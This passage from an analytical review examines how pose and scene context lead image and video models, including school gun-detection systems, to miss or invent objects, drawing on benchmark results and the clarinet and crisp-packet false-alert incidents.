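The study compares this detector with the hand branch alone and with several earlier detectors. One of these, YOLOv3, searches the whole picture and makes no separate use of pose. It is a later version of a detector that Nemes and Jordan tested. The main test set has 300 pictures from YouTube videos of shooting practice, which the researchers also darkened and shrank to imitate bad light and distant cameras. Another 300 pictures come from the Monash Guns Dataset, which shows people with handguns in various surveillance scenes.

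On the original practice pictures, adding the skeleton to the hand branch raised recall from 0.737 to 0.838 and lowered precision from 0.973 to 0.919. These rates and the number of guns in each set are enough to work out how many guns each detector found and how many false alarms it raised.

| Test pictures | YOLOv3 | Hand branch alone | Hand and skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting practice, 297 guns | 177 found, 46 false | 219 found, 6 false | 249 found, 22 false |
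| The same, darkened | 148 found, 36 false | 196 found, 5 false | 227 found, 27 false |
| The same, at half size | 135 found, 19 false | 225 found, 8 false | 260 found, 25 false |
| Monash scenes, 300 guns | 54 found, 9 false | 61 found, 2 false | 101 found, 11 false |

On the original pictures, the skeleton helped the detector find 30 more guns but also raised the number of false alarms by 16. Average precision, which covers all possible thresholds for reporting a gun, rose from 79.1 to 83.9 on these pictures and from 24.7 to 34.7 on the Monash scenes. Lowering the threshold would also find more guns, but that changes only response bias and would not raise average precision, so the skeleton did supply information about who was armed, at least in pictures like these. It helped most on the Monash scenes, where the hand branch alone found only a fifth of the guns.

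The comparison with YOLOv3 brings out a different use of pose. The hand branch uses the skeleton only to decide where to look, and its classifier is the same network that YOLOv3 uses to extract features. Yet it found 42 more guns than YOLOv3 in the original pictures and raised 40 fewer false alarms, partly because it never examines anything outside a hand. Letting pose choose where to look improved precision and recall together, whereas letting it count as evidence of a gun improved recall at the expense of precision. (The two detectors differ in other ways too, so the choice of region may not explain the whole gap.)

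Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues show examples of pose both helping and misleading a detector. In two pictures, the hand branch misses a gun, once because the gun is almost completely hidden and once because it is blurred. The full detector finds both guns from the person's clear shooting pose. In a third picture, the hand branch classifies every hand correctly, but the full detector reports a gun in the right hand of someone holding another object. The researchers attribute this error to the combination of the object and the body pose.

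That third picture comes close to showing action context override direct evidence, since one network rejected a gun from the pixels of the hand alone. But the researchers had to train a new network to add the skeleton, and its hand branch may have learned somewhat different features. To isolate the skeleton's effect, one would give the same trained detector the same hand with a different skeleton, such as one with the arm hanging down.

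### When nearly every picture contains a gun

The practice set has 297 guns in 300 pictures, and the Monash set has 300 guns in 300 pictures. The paper describes no pictures of people aiming a harmless object, though it lists phones, keys and wallets as a likely source of false alarms that future work should address. The results show that a shooting pose helps the detector find guns when most of the people pictured have one. They don't show how the detector responds to someone pointing a harmless object such as an umbrella.

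The training pictures make errors likely. They come from videos of a man holding a handgun in various shooting poses, from more footage of shooting practice, and from the video game *Watch Dogs 2*, in which the researchers filmed a character during shooting animations. An outstretched arm in these pictures nearly always holds a gun, and many of the "no handgun" examples are presumably the same person's other hand, hanging at the side. A detector trained on them can therefore learn to treat a raised arm as near proof of a gun.

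Researchers could test the effect of pose directly by photographing the same people aiming and standing at ease, with a handgun and with a phone of similar size. If the detector reported guns in 1% of the pictures of relaxed people with phones and in 20% of those of people aiming phones, the difference would measure that effect. The fingers would have to cover the same amount of the phone in both sets of pictures.

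Precision also depends on how common guns are, and outside a test set they are very rare. Suppose cameras record a million hands, ten of which hold a handgun, and the full detector finds 84% of the guns and raises a false alarm for one harmless hand in 1,000. It will find about eight guns and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.8%, compared with 92% on the practice pictures. If the hand branch alone raised 6 false alarms for every 22 raised by the full detector, as it did on those pictures, it would raise about 270 and find about seven guns. Adding the skeleton would then find one more gun but raise about 730 more false alarms, whereas in the test it found two extra guns for every extra false alarm.

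That drawback may still be acceptable, because a missed gun can lead to deaths. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that a 17-year-old killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, although the school had gun-detection software. The system missed the weapon because the shooter was too far from the cameras. The skeleton branch is supposed to solve this problem, and it did help to find 35 more guns in the half-size pictures. But it can only help if the person adopts a recognisable pose within view of a camera, and someone carrying a gun at their side may not.

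### A clarinet in Florida

Two school incidents in late 2025 seem to show how such a detector would respond to harmless objects. Both involved commercial systems, and neither company has published as detailed a description of its software as the one for the handgun detector.

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes, a company that scans schools' camera footage for weapons, sent an alert about Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert described a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms until dispatchers looked at the image more closely and said the object might be a band instrument. The officer then found a student with a clarinet in the band room.

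WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County...* (2025) draws on the police report, which says the boy was also wearing a tactical vest. He had come as a military character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day. He told the officer he didn't know he had been holding the clarinet in a way that could set off an alert.

Several people have connected the alert with the way the student held his clarinet. The principal wrote to families that a student "holding a musical instrument as if it were a weapon" had triggered the lockdown. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told The Washington Post that the boy appeared to aim the clarinet at a door and strongly resembled a shooter. These statements describe what people saw in the image and do not explain how the software arrived at its score. A sheriff's office in neighbouring Volusia County, which also uses ZeroEyes,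 says the system looks for objects resembling weapons.

Such software could nevertheless have learned to use pose. According to The Washington Post, developers usually train these systems on large collections of examples, such as images of people holding guns. A network trained on them may come to associate a rifle with raised elbows and a cheek against the stock, much as other networks have associated cows with grass. But the software may have mistaken the clarinet, a long dark tube, for a gun barrel without using anything else about the boy. The camouflage and vest, which count as scene context because they are other objects in the picture, are a third possible cause. The claim that pose caused the alert is an inference, and nobody has reported a test that would separate pose from the other two causes.

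There is better evidence that the pose affected the people involved. ZeroEyes says trained employees, recruited from the military and law enforcement, review alerts before they go out. Alaimo defended the decision by describing the boy's posture. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, argues that a reviewer who is told that a computer has detected a gun, and that seconds may matter, will tend to confirm the detection.

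Human review is a weaker check than it seems if the reviewer can be misled by the same cues as the software. Suppose the software mistakes a shouldered clarinet for a rifle, and the reviewer sees the same pose and agrees. Treating these as two independent findings counts the pose twice. A reviewer who first saw only the object, cropped from the picture, would give a more independent opinion.

"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," said Alaimo of ZeroEyes, and the district's superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended. This defence makes sense if an alert means only that a gun is possible. If missing an armed intruder is 999 times as bad as a needless lockdown, sending an alert is worthwhile whenever the probability of a gun exceeds 0.1%. A reviewer could then believe that the object was probably a clarinet and still send the police. Context would have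 raised the probability of a gun past a very low threshold without determining what the reviewer thought the object was, so the false alarm would not be an override.

How low the threshold should be depends on how much harm a false alarm can do, and armed officers searching a school for a gunman are themselves a danger. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network also warns of "alarm fatigue". Staff who find that alerts are nearly always false may react too slowly to a real one.

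### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns handcuffed Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an alert from Omnilert's Gun Detect software. Allen had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes Gun Detect as a program that examines camera footage for objects resembling firearms. Omnilert's staff review any alert above a set threshold before it goes to the school.

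The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, gives the school officials' timeline. Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the school system's safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who did not know it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local police precinct. Police arrived at 7:23.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and published a report in November 2025. According to the report, the software issued the alert because of how Allen moved his hand, "including its position and angle", and did not identify the crisp packet itself as a threat. He was holding an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", at a slight angle near his hip or pocket.

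This is an official finding that action context caused the alert, which would make the case more informative than the clarinet case. However, the passages that The Banner quotes describe the hand, not how the software works, and an Omnilert spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. If so, the object evidence itself was misleading. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the packet looked like a gun.

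The two explanations may describe the same thing. A hand near the hip is not a shooting stance, so a skeleton like the one in Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues' detector would probably have contributed little. But a box around a small object also includes some of the fingers, and software with no separate information about pose could mistake a curled hand with something shiny sticking out at an angle for a pistol. Whether this counts as the hand's position or the object's appearance depends on how one separates the two. The claim that pose drove the alert is again an inference, though an inspector general supported it.

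The inspector general also concluded that the system had shown no bias, because the software considers neither race nor gender and focuses on a moving object. This reasoning is weak, because a detector can make more mistakes about some groups without taking race as an input, for example if its training pictures included few people from those groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He questions how well the technology works on Black people, especially those with darker skin, and whether the principal would have reported white students.

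According to the report, the school system has received thousands of alerts since it bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% of them called for contacting the police. The rest may not all have been mistakes of the same kind, but a rate this low is expected when a detector searches footage from thousands of cameras for something very rare.

Allen and three friends sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert Litigation*, an account by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants as Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The students allege that police unlawfully stopped and searched them, that the schools lacked adequate procedures for false alerts, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems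 until they have proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says the complaint alleges that the software flagged the packet as a gun with 90% confidence and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake. No court has yet tested these claims. Even if the confidence figure is right, it should not be read as a 90% chance that the object was a gun. Fewer than one alert in 100 warrants a call to the police, so scores this high could be accurate as probabilities only if they were rare and the alerts that received them were far more reliable than the rest.

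Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises the complaint's claim that the system "had read Allen's hand movements" and mistaken the packet for a gun. This claim combines the inspector general's explanation with the company's. The students' lawyers could have taken the point about his hand from the inspector general's report, so the claim is not independent evidence about the software.

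If the complaint is correct, Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert on as a possible gun, and the schools' safety staff then rejected it within two minutes. Their quick decision suggests that a person could see from the available images that there was no good evidence of a weapon, but it does not prove that the packet was plainly visible. The inspector general described it as an unidentified item, which suggests that it was not. In that case, the alert would not count as an override.

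The principal's role in the incident had more to do with a missed message than with the image. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in could overlook the text cancelling the alert, and recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Baltimore County Public Schools accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners. In its *Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued with the police eight days after the incident, the district had already promised further steps to make sure staff understood the procedures.

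None of those measures changes how the software responds to a hand. If Omnilert still has the footage, it could rerun the original frame with everything hidden except the packet and the fingers, and then with the packet replaced by an empty hand in the same position. The inspector general's explanation would gain support if the score stayed high for the empty hand, and the company's would if the score fell sharply.

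## How often do image models miss or invent objects in unlikely scenes?

School alerts like those in Florida and Baltimore County prove that detectors make mistakes, but they don't show how often unusual surroundings cause those mistakes. To measure that, researchers find or make pictures in which an object appears somewhere unlikely, or is missing where one would expect it, and count a model's errors. Nearly all of these tests vary the scene or the other objects in it, so we can learn little from them about the effect of what people in a picture are doing.

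### Animals, an elephant and swapped backgrounds

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested animal recognition on photographs from twenty camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Models trained on a handful of sites did poorly at new ones, and classifiers had more trouble than detectors. Both lighting and background differed between sites, so the test does not isolate the effect of context. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognising wildlife in new regions, evaluates its model on the same photographs.

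Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of one photograph, pasted them into another, and compared what detectors found before and after. A detector that recognised many objects in a living room missed a pasted elephant at many of the positions they tried. The elephant was the same each time, so its appearance alone cannot explain why the detector found it in some places and not in others. However, pasted objects have unnatural edges and lighting, which can confuse a detector in any scene.

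Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for such editing effects in *Noise or Signal*. They took pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced each object's background with one from either another picture of the same class or a picture of a random class. Both versions were edited, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a model relies on the background. They found that mismatched backgrounds led models to wrong answers, and that models could often identify the class from the background alone.

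### POPE and its labels

Those tests used classifiers and detectors. The standard test of whether vision-language models report absent objects has been POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions published in 2023. The usual version has 500 COCO photographs, each with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?"

The questions about absent objects come in three sets. The first uses random objects, the second uses objects that are common in the whole collection, and the third, called adversarial, uses objects that often occur together with those in the picture. The photographs and the questions about present objects are the same in all three, so comparing the sets shows how much a plausible setting increases false reports. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 models, including InternVL2.5-26B, which wrongly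 answered "yes" to 4% of the random questions, 15% of the common ones and 24% of the adversarial ones. For the larger InternVL2.5-78B, the figures were 1%, 5% and 7%.

Some of these answers were correct but counted as errors because the labels were wrong. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all the pictures and found that in 2.2% of the adversarial questions the supposedly absent object was there, often half hidden or in the background. Another 7.3% of the questions were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether an airport vehicle counts as a car. Both figures were much lower for random objects. Faulty questions cannot explain a rise of 20 percentage points, but they could explain much of the smaller rise for InternVL2.5-78B.

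The labels for present objects were worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, the recall of the model Ovis2-8B rose from 86.0% to 94.6%, so most of its apparent misses came from wrong labels or ambiguous questions. Many models now exceed 90% on both kinds of question, and the best models' POPE scores barely differ.

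Scores also depend on how the tester extracts the answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes several methods, such as searching the model's text for "yes" or "no". It reports that its researchers could not determine which method had produced any of the published scores they surveyed.

### How ORIC picks its questions

Li and colleagues designed ORIC to be harder than POPE by choosing objects that conflict with their surroundings. ORIC has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

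For the "yes" questions, a program measures how much of the picture each kind of object covers and divides the objects into a larger and a smaller half. It gives GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asks whether each of the smaller ones would be present. The objects for which GPT-5 answers "no" are in the picture but unexpected, and the program picks from these at random for its questions.

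For the "no" questions, the program uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The program first finds the photograph that looks most like the one in question. For each object known to be absent from the original, it then scores a sentence such as "an image contains an oven" against the similar photograph, and it keeps the objects with the highest scores.

Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in only six. They judged the conflict between object and setting to be strong in 169 of the others and borderline in 125, or about four in ten. A set made up entirely of strong conflicts would probably be harder.

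This method may also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. Every "yes" question is about an object that GPT-5 did not predict from the names of the other objects. If GPT-5 relies on the same predictions when it is shown the picture, it will miss more of these objects than a model that makes different predictions.

### What the models scored

The main score is *macro F1*, the average of the F1 score for "yes" answers and the F1 score for "no" answers. On a balanced set like ORIC, random guessing scores about 50. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision always answered "no", which gave it an F1 of 66.7 for "no" and zero for "yes", so its macro F1 was 33.3.

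The table shows results for some of the 20 models Li and colleagues tested in 2025. "Missed" is the share of present objects that the model marked as absent, and "invented" is the share of absent objects that it marked as present.

| Model | Macro F1, POPE | Macro F1, ORIC | Missed, ORIC | Invented, ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 29% | 13% |
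| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 28% | 18% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0 | 74.8 | 18% | 31% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 | 8% | 45% |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 | 51% | 18% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62% | 8% |

(The paper prints a figure for GPT-5 that implies 11% invented, but its other figures for the model imply 13%.)

The models score within five points of each other on POPE, but their scores span almost 18 points on ORIC. Much of the difference in the last two columns is response bias. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects the user names, finds nearly every object present but also reports nearly half of the absent ones, while GLM-4v-9B rarely invents objects but misses most of those present. GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 are slightly biased towards answering "no".

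GPT-5 scored 78.6 on the benchmark, well above its 60.8 in the 50-question pilot described earlier. The benchmark gives a better estimate, because the researchers chose the pilot's replacements by hand, and with only 50 questions a score of 60 could easily be 14 points too high or too low.

Li and colleagues also compared the chosen objects with objects picked at random. GPT-5 reported seeing 3.9% of the absent objects when they were picked at random and 15.6% when CLIP chose them. The rate rose from 2.9% to 16.1% for Qwen3-VL and from 2.2% to 18.3% for InternVL3. Misses were already common with random objects, and the three models' miss rates rose by only half to two thirds when GPT-5 chose the present objects, for example from 18.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5. Misleading scenes thus had a larger relative effect on false reports, which rose four- to eightfold from a very low base.

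Wrong labels probably inflate these figures a little because, as on POPE, a plausible object is more likely to be in the picture but unlabelled. They cannot be the main cause, because when people relabelled 200 of the questions, Qwen3-VL scored 78.6 against the new labels, about the same as on the full set.

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors that persisted however they phrased the question. About half involved an expectation from the whole scene. Most of the others involved a pair of objects that usually go together, and some involved a nearly complete set with one item missing. The researchers conclude that whole scenes are the hardest kind of context for models. But about half of the questions in their hand check were also of that kind, so whole scenes may be no harder than the other kinds. If anything, nearly complete sets were overrepresented among the errors, making up roughly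 a tenth of the questions but a fifth of the errors.

### Do smaller objects explain the drop?

Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to context, but the objects in ORIC's questions may also be harder to see than those in POPE's, as in the pilot. The objects in ORIC's "yes" questions are chosen from the smaller half of those in each picture. Of these, 45% are small, compared with 28% on POPE, and 14% are large, compared with 37%.

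In the pilot, CLIP's scores were lower for the new present objects than for the old ones (20.8 against 23.8). Li and colleagues read this as a sign that the new objects suited the scene less. But a small object's name may also score lower simply because the object takes up less of the picture.

However, the researchers published recall by object size. "Small" means an area of less than 24 × 24 in the paper's units, and "large" means at least 96 × 96.

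| Model | Small, POPE → ORIC | Medium, POPE → ORIC | Large, POPE → ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2% → 67.9% | 88.5% → 71.7% | 94.3% → 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% → 70.0% | 89.7% → 77.7% | 96.4% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% → 63.6% | 90.4% → 77.6% | 96.3% → 86.5% |
| Emu3-Chat | 68.2% → 38.7% | 81.0% → 56.6% | 94.2% → 72.0% |

Recall fell by about ten points or more in every size group. The different mix of sizes explains only a small part of the overall drop. GPT-5's recall on POPE averages 87.8%. If it kept the same recall in each size group but had ORIC's mix, the average would be 84.7%. Its actual recall on ORIC, averaged the same way, is 71.7%, so the mix accounts for about 3 of the 16 points. For the other three models, the mix accounts for between 16% and 23% of the drop.

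Size is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, though it still could. The size groups are broad, and the largest "medium" object has 16 times the area of the smallest. ORIC's objects always come from the smaller half of those in their picture, so they could be smaller than POPE's within each group. Even a large ORIC object shares its picture with something larger, which may partly cover it. The table also doesn't account for blur, lighting or unusual angles, and the photographer may not have aimed at an object that people don't expect in the scene.

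A fixed-object test avoids all of these problems because it changes only the surroundings and keeps the object's size, sharpness and viewing angle the same.

Size cannot explain invented objects in the same way, because an absent object has no size. The matching test for invented objects is to remove an object from a photograph and ask the model about it before and after the removal. *CFCamo* (2026), a paper on detecting camouflaged objects, lists one such test, BEAF, and a related one, HalluSegBench, which replaces the object with a different one.

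### The same object against 260 backgrounds

The largest fixed-object test so far is by Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?* They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs. To make backgrounds, they erased the original object from 260 other photographs and used software to fill the gap, a technique called *inpainting*. They pasted up to four examples of each of 918 kinds of object onto every background, which gave almost 954,000 pictures.

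To measure how badly an object fits a background, the researchers compared it with the object that used to be there. An image classifier stores a list of numbers for each class, and the lists for classes that it treats as similar point in similar directions. The researchers calculated the distance between two classes as

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists

and averaged it over ten classifiers, after putting them all on the same scale. For a background that once contained a hen, other birds are close and most household objects are far away.

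Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, mainly classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between object and background grew, averaging 14.5 percentage points lower for the most distant 25 classes than for the closest 25. Some of the drop could still be due to the objects, because the kinds that are hard to recognise may be distant from more of the backgrounds. The researchers therefore adjusted for each object's position and size and for how hard each cut-out and each background was in general, which in effect compares the same cut-out on near and distant backgrounds. The drop shrank to 9.9 points, but accuracy still declined with distance in all 35 models.

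Even in a carefully designed test, a third of the apparent effect thus came from things other than the match between object and background. The rest is good evidence that scene context matters, but accuracy no longer followed the same curve when the researchers measured distance by word meanings or a dictionary's hierarchy of categories. The result therefore concerns backgrounds of objects that *classifiers* treat as very different from the one shown, which may not be the scenes that people would find most unlikely. A minority of backgrounds, more often rooms, roads and other human settings than natural ones, even made distant objects easier to recognise.

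Bersch and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had detected the object and then discarded the evidence. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches, processes them together and combines the results into an answer. In some of its errors, many patches had indicated the right object. The right answer was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A simple rule that sometimes switched to the second choice corrected 4,277 of them and made 456 correct answers wrong, so the network's output still contained usable evidence of the object.

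These "found-but-lost" cases are the closest thing in this test to context overriding object evidence, but they became only slightly more common as the distance grew. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, few patches indicated the object at all. That looks more like weak object evidence, although the surroundings could have weakened it, because a transformer mixes information between patches at every layer.

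### Inpainted objects

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* covers six small vision-language models, which, unlike those 35 models, can answer in sentences. Its researchers took COCO photographs without people or animals, erased one object from each, and used an image generator to paint in another of similar real-world size. The new object suited the scene well, moderately or badly, based on how closely the words for the object and the scene are related. As a control, they also replaced the original object with another of the same kind, such as a different laptop. They then gave each model the object's position and asked for its name.

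| Object at the marked position | Share named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original, or a new one of the same kind | about 80% |
| A different kind that suits the scene well | about 50% |
| A different kind that suits it moderately or badly | about 40% |

Accuracy was about 40 points lower for the most unsuitable objects than for the original ones, but 30 of those points were lost even when the original was replaced with a different kind of object that belonged in the scene. The control shows that inpainting did not lower accuracy, so the new kinds of object were probably less familiar or harder to draw and name. Comparing only a laptop with a ham on the same desk would have overestimated the effect of the scene about fourfold.

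They also covered the object's surroundings with random noise, leaving the object itself unchanged. For objects that fit the scene poorly, accuracy kept improving as the noise increased, which supports the idea that the scene had misled the models. But moderate noise also helped with objects that fit the scene well, probably by making them stand out, so only the extra improvement for poorly fitting objects is evidence of misleading context.

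*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger collection, with 97,722 COCO photographs that each contain one inpainted object. Three vision-language models judged whether each object belonged. They agreed on 73,929 photographs, and in 64,879 of these they judged the object out of place. The collection can help train models to judge whether an object fits a scene, but it cannot give a fair rate of missed objects, because the check on the inpainting tended to remove the objects most likely to be missed. The researchers discarded every picture in which a detector, YOLOv8x, failed to find the new object after three attempts. In their own trial, the detector had overlooked about a third of the objects that people judged to be successfully painted.

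### Unusual company

An object can also be in unusual company without being in an unusual place. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how unusual a pair of objects is from how often they appear together in COCO photographs:

NPMI = log[p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B))] / −log p(A and B)

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) ranges from −1 for objects that never appear together to 1 for objects that always do. Suppose two objects each appear in 10% of photographs. By chance they would appear together in 1%, which gives an NPMI of 0. If they appear together in 5%, the NPMI is about 0.54, and if they appear together in 0.1%, it is about −0.33.

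For each kind of object, the researchers compared photographs of it in typical pairings, such as a skateboard with a person, and unusual ones, such as a skateboard with a cat. All the models they tested did worse on the unusual pairings. The gap was 5.4 points for the best detector and 9.5 for CLIP. It was 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on about five times as many images, so more data of the same kind had evidently not solved the problem.

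These comparisons use different examples of the same kind of object, so a skateboard near a cat may be harder to recognise because it is half hidden in a corner. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes, called STRANGE-Bench, and instructed the image generator to show every object in full. DINOv3, a general-purpose image model that the researchers had fine-tuned on COCO, had an F1 of 92.0 for single objects in unusual settings. Its F1 fell to 48.0 when four unusual accompanying objects were added, but was 88.6 with four typical ones. People had little trouble with such scenes, and other models coped much better than DINOv3. Grounding DINO averaged 90.9 with unusual accompanying objects and 93.3 with typical ones. The gaps were also smaller for LLaVA-OneVision, the only model in the study that answers in text.

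The researchers filtered these scenes too, keeping only those in which another model could find every object they had asked for. They applied the filter to both typical and unusual scenes, so the comparison is fairer than a miss rate from the inpainted collection by Yang and colleagues would be. However, if the filtering model is also worse at finding objects in unusual combinations, the unusual scenes that passed will be the clearer ones, and the true gap will be larger than the measured one.

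### More recent models

Most of the vision-language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on 4,500 multiple-choice questions about things that are rare but real. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114, and the question is what he wrote. The questions test a model's expectations from language and general knowledge, and only some of the questions involve scene context.

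The researchers first asked each question without the picture to get the model's default answer. They then dropped the questions it had answered correctly and counted how often its answers to the rest stayed the same when it was shown the picture.

| Model | Correct with the picture | Kept its original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% |
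| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.9% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.2% | 55.6% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong in 30.1% of cases, and in 26.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer as it had without the picture. That is nearly nine in ten of its errors, and the same holds for Gemini and Claude. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, only a third would match the answer given without the picture. This does not prove that the models recognised the right answer in the picture and then overrode it, because the answer they expected may simply be the most plausible wrong option.

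In Ma and colleagues' overall figures, larger models are better at resisting their expectations. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the share of original answers kept falls from 51.5% in the smallest model to 30.0% in the largest. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are no better, which may be true of some types of question.

GPT-5.5's 69.9% doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-5, which scored 78.6 on ORIC. Ma and colleagues' questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, compared with 50% on ORIC. Ma and colleagues also exclude every question on which the model's expectation was right. ORIC includes many such questions, because GPT-5 will correctly expect some of the absent objects to be absent.

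## Do video models report actions and places that the footage does not show?

In a still picture, a person's pose is usually a clue to something else, such as what is in their hand. Video models often have to answer questions about the behaviour itself, such as whether somebody is cooking. The person's movement is then the direct evidence, and the place and objects are context. If the question is about the place, the walls, floor and furniture are the direct evidence, and the action is context. In both cases, the context can mislead the model.

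*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, uses the term "context-driven fabrication" for reports of an action or event that fits the objects or the setting but has no visual support. For example, a model may report that a watermelon broke when someone shot it, although the watermelon stays whole in the video. The survey separately classifies mistakes about a visible movement, such as reporting that someone stood up when they sat down.

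### From the place to the action

Researchers have long known that action recognition software relies on scenery, and Choi, Gao and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019). *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) measured it with edited clips that show a person from one video against the background of another, such as somebody eating ice cream on a basketball court. Each model chose among the person's action, the action that matched the background, and three unrelated actions.

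| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action | Chose an unrelated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a video classifier | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| CLIP | 29% | 54% | 17% |
| SigLIP2, similar to CLIP | 25% | 59% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| InternVL3-78B | 46% | 48% | 6% |

Nearly nine in ten of InternVL3-78B's errors matched the background. The model is about ten times the size of InternVL3-8B and made fewer errors unrelated to the background, but it made errors that matched the background almost as often as the smaller model did.

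Some of this reliance is reasonable. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each clip, so their input contained no movement. If the editing cut out the person without the object they were using, the clip also lost some evidence for the action. Backgrounds also help in ordinary videos. When Zhou and colleagues gave Slow-Only just the cut-out person, its accuracy on ordinary clips of 50 actions fell from 50% to 23%.

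Distinctive backgrounds misled the models most. When CLIP had to choose from 400 actions, it answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the clips with a weather presenter's background. Backgrounds never led it to answer "playing clarinet", presumably because people play clarinets in many places.

### A boxing match in a library

*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the action in a video affects the place that models report, and whether the place affects the action they report. It used UNSCENE, a set of 1,320 YouTube videos. In 719 of them, people do something unusual for the place, such as boxing in a library. The other 601 show places without people. Models reported that the boxers were in a boxing ring, and that somebody was skiing or snowboarding on an empty, snow-covered mountain.

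To write the questions, the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo a description of the real place and asked which actions were likely there, or gave it the real action and asked for likely places. They did not give it the videos. For someone kicking a ball on a basketball court, it suggested actions such as dunking and places such as a football pitch. Each test paired a yes-or-no question about the real action or place with one about a false suggestion, and a model got credit only if it answered both correctly.

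| Model | Action, no people in video | Action, unusual place | Place, unusual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| VideoChat | 34% | 22% | 24% |
| Chat-UniVi | 7% | 23% | 23% |
| VideoChat2 | 31% | 42% | 51% |
| ST-LLM | 25% | 44% | 36% |
| MASH-VLM | 55% | 38% | 80% |

Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score 25%, and always answering "yes" would score zero. The scores of 6% and 7% therefore suggest response bias more than any influence of place or action. The scores also combine two errors, because a model fails if it accepts the false suggestion or rejects the truth. UNSCENE has no matching set of videos with usual combinations, such as people boxing in boxing rings, so it shows that these hallucinations happen but not how much the unusual combinations add to the error rate.

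The five older models did about equally badly on actions in unusual places (27% on average) and on the places themselves (28%). MASH-VLM, which Bae and colleagues designed to separate information about appearance and motion, did much better than the older models on the places but worse than two of them on the actions.

In the boxing ring example, action context seems to override plain evidence about a place, since a library is easy to recognise. But the videos show the boxers' movements and equipment together, and a model might also report a ring if it saw only a pair of boxing gloves on a library table.

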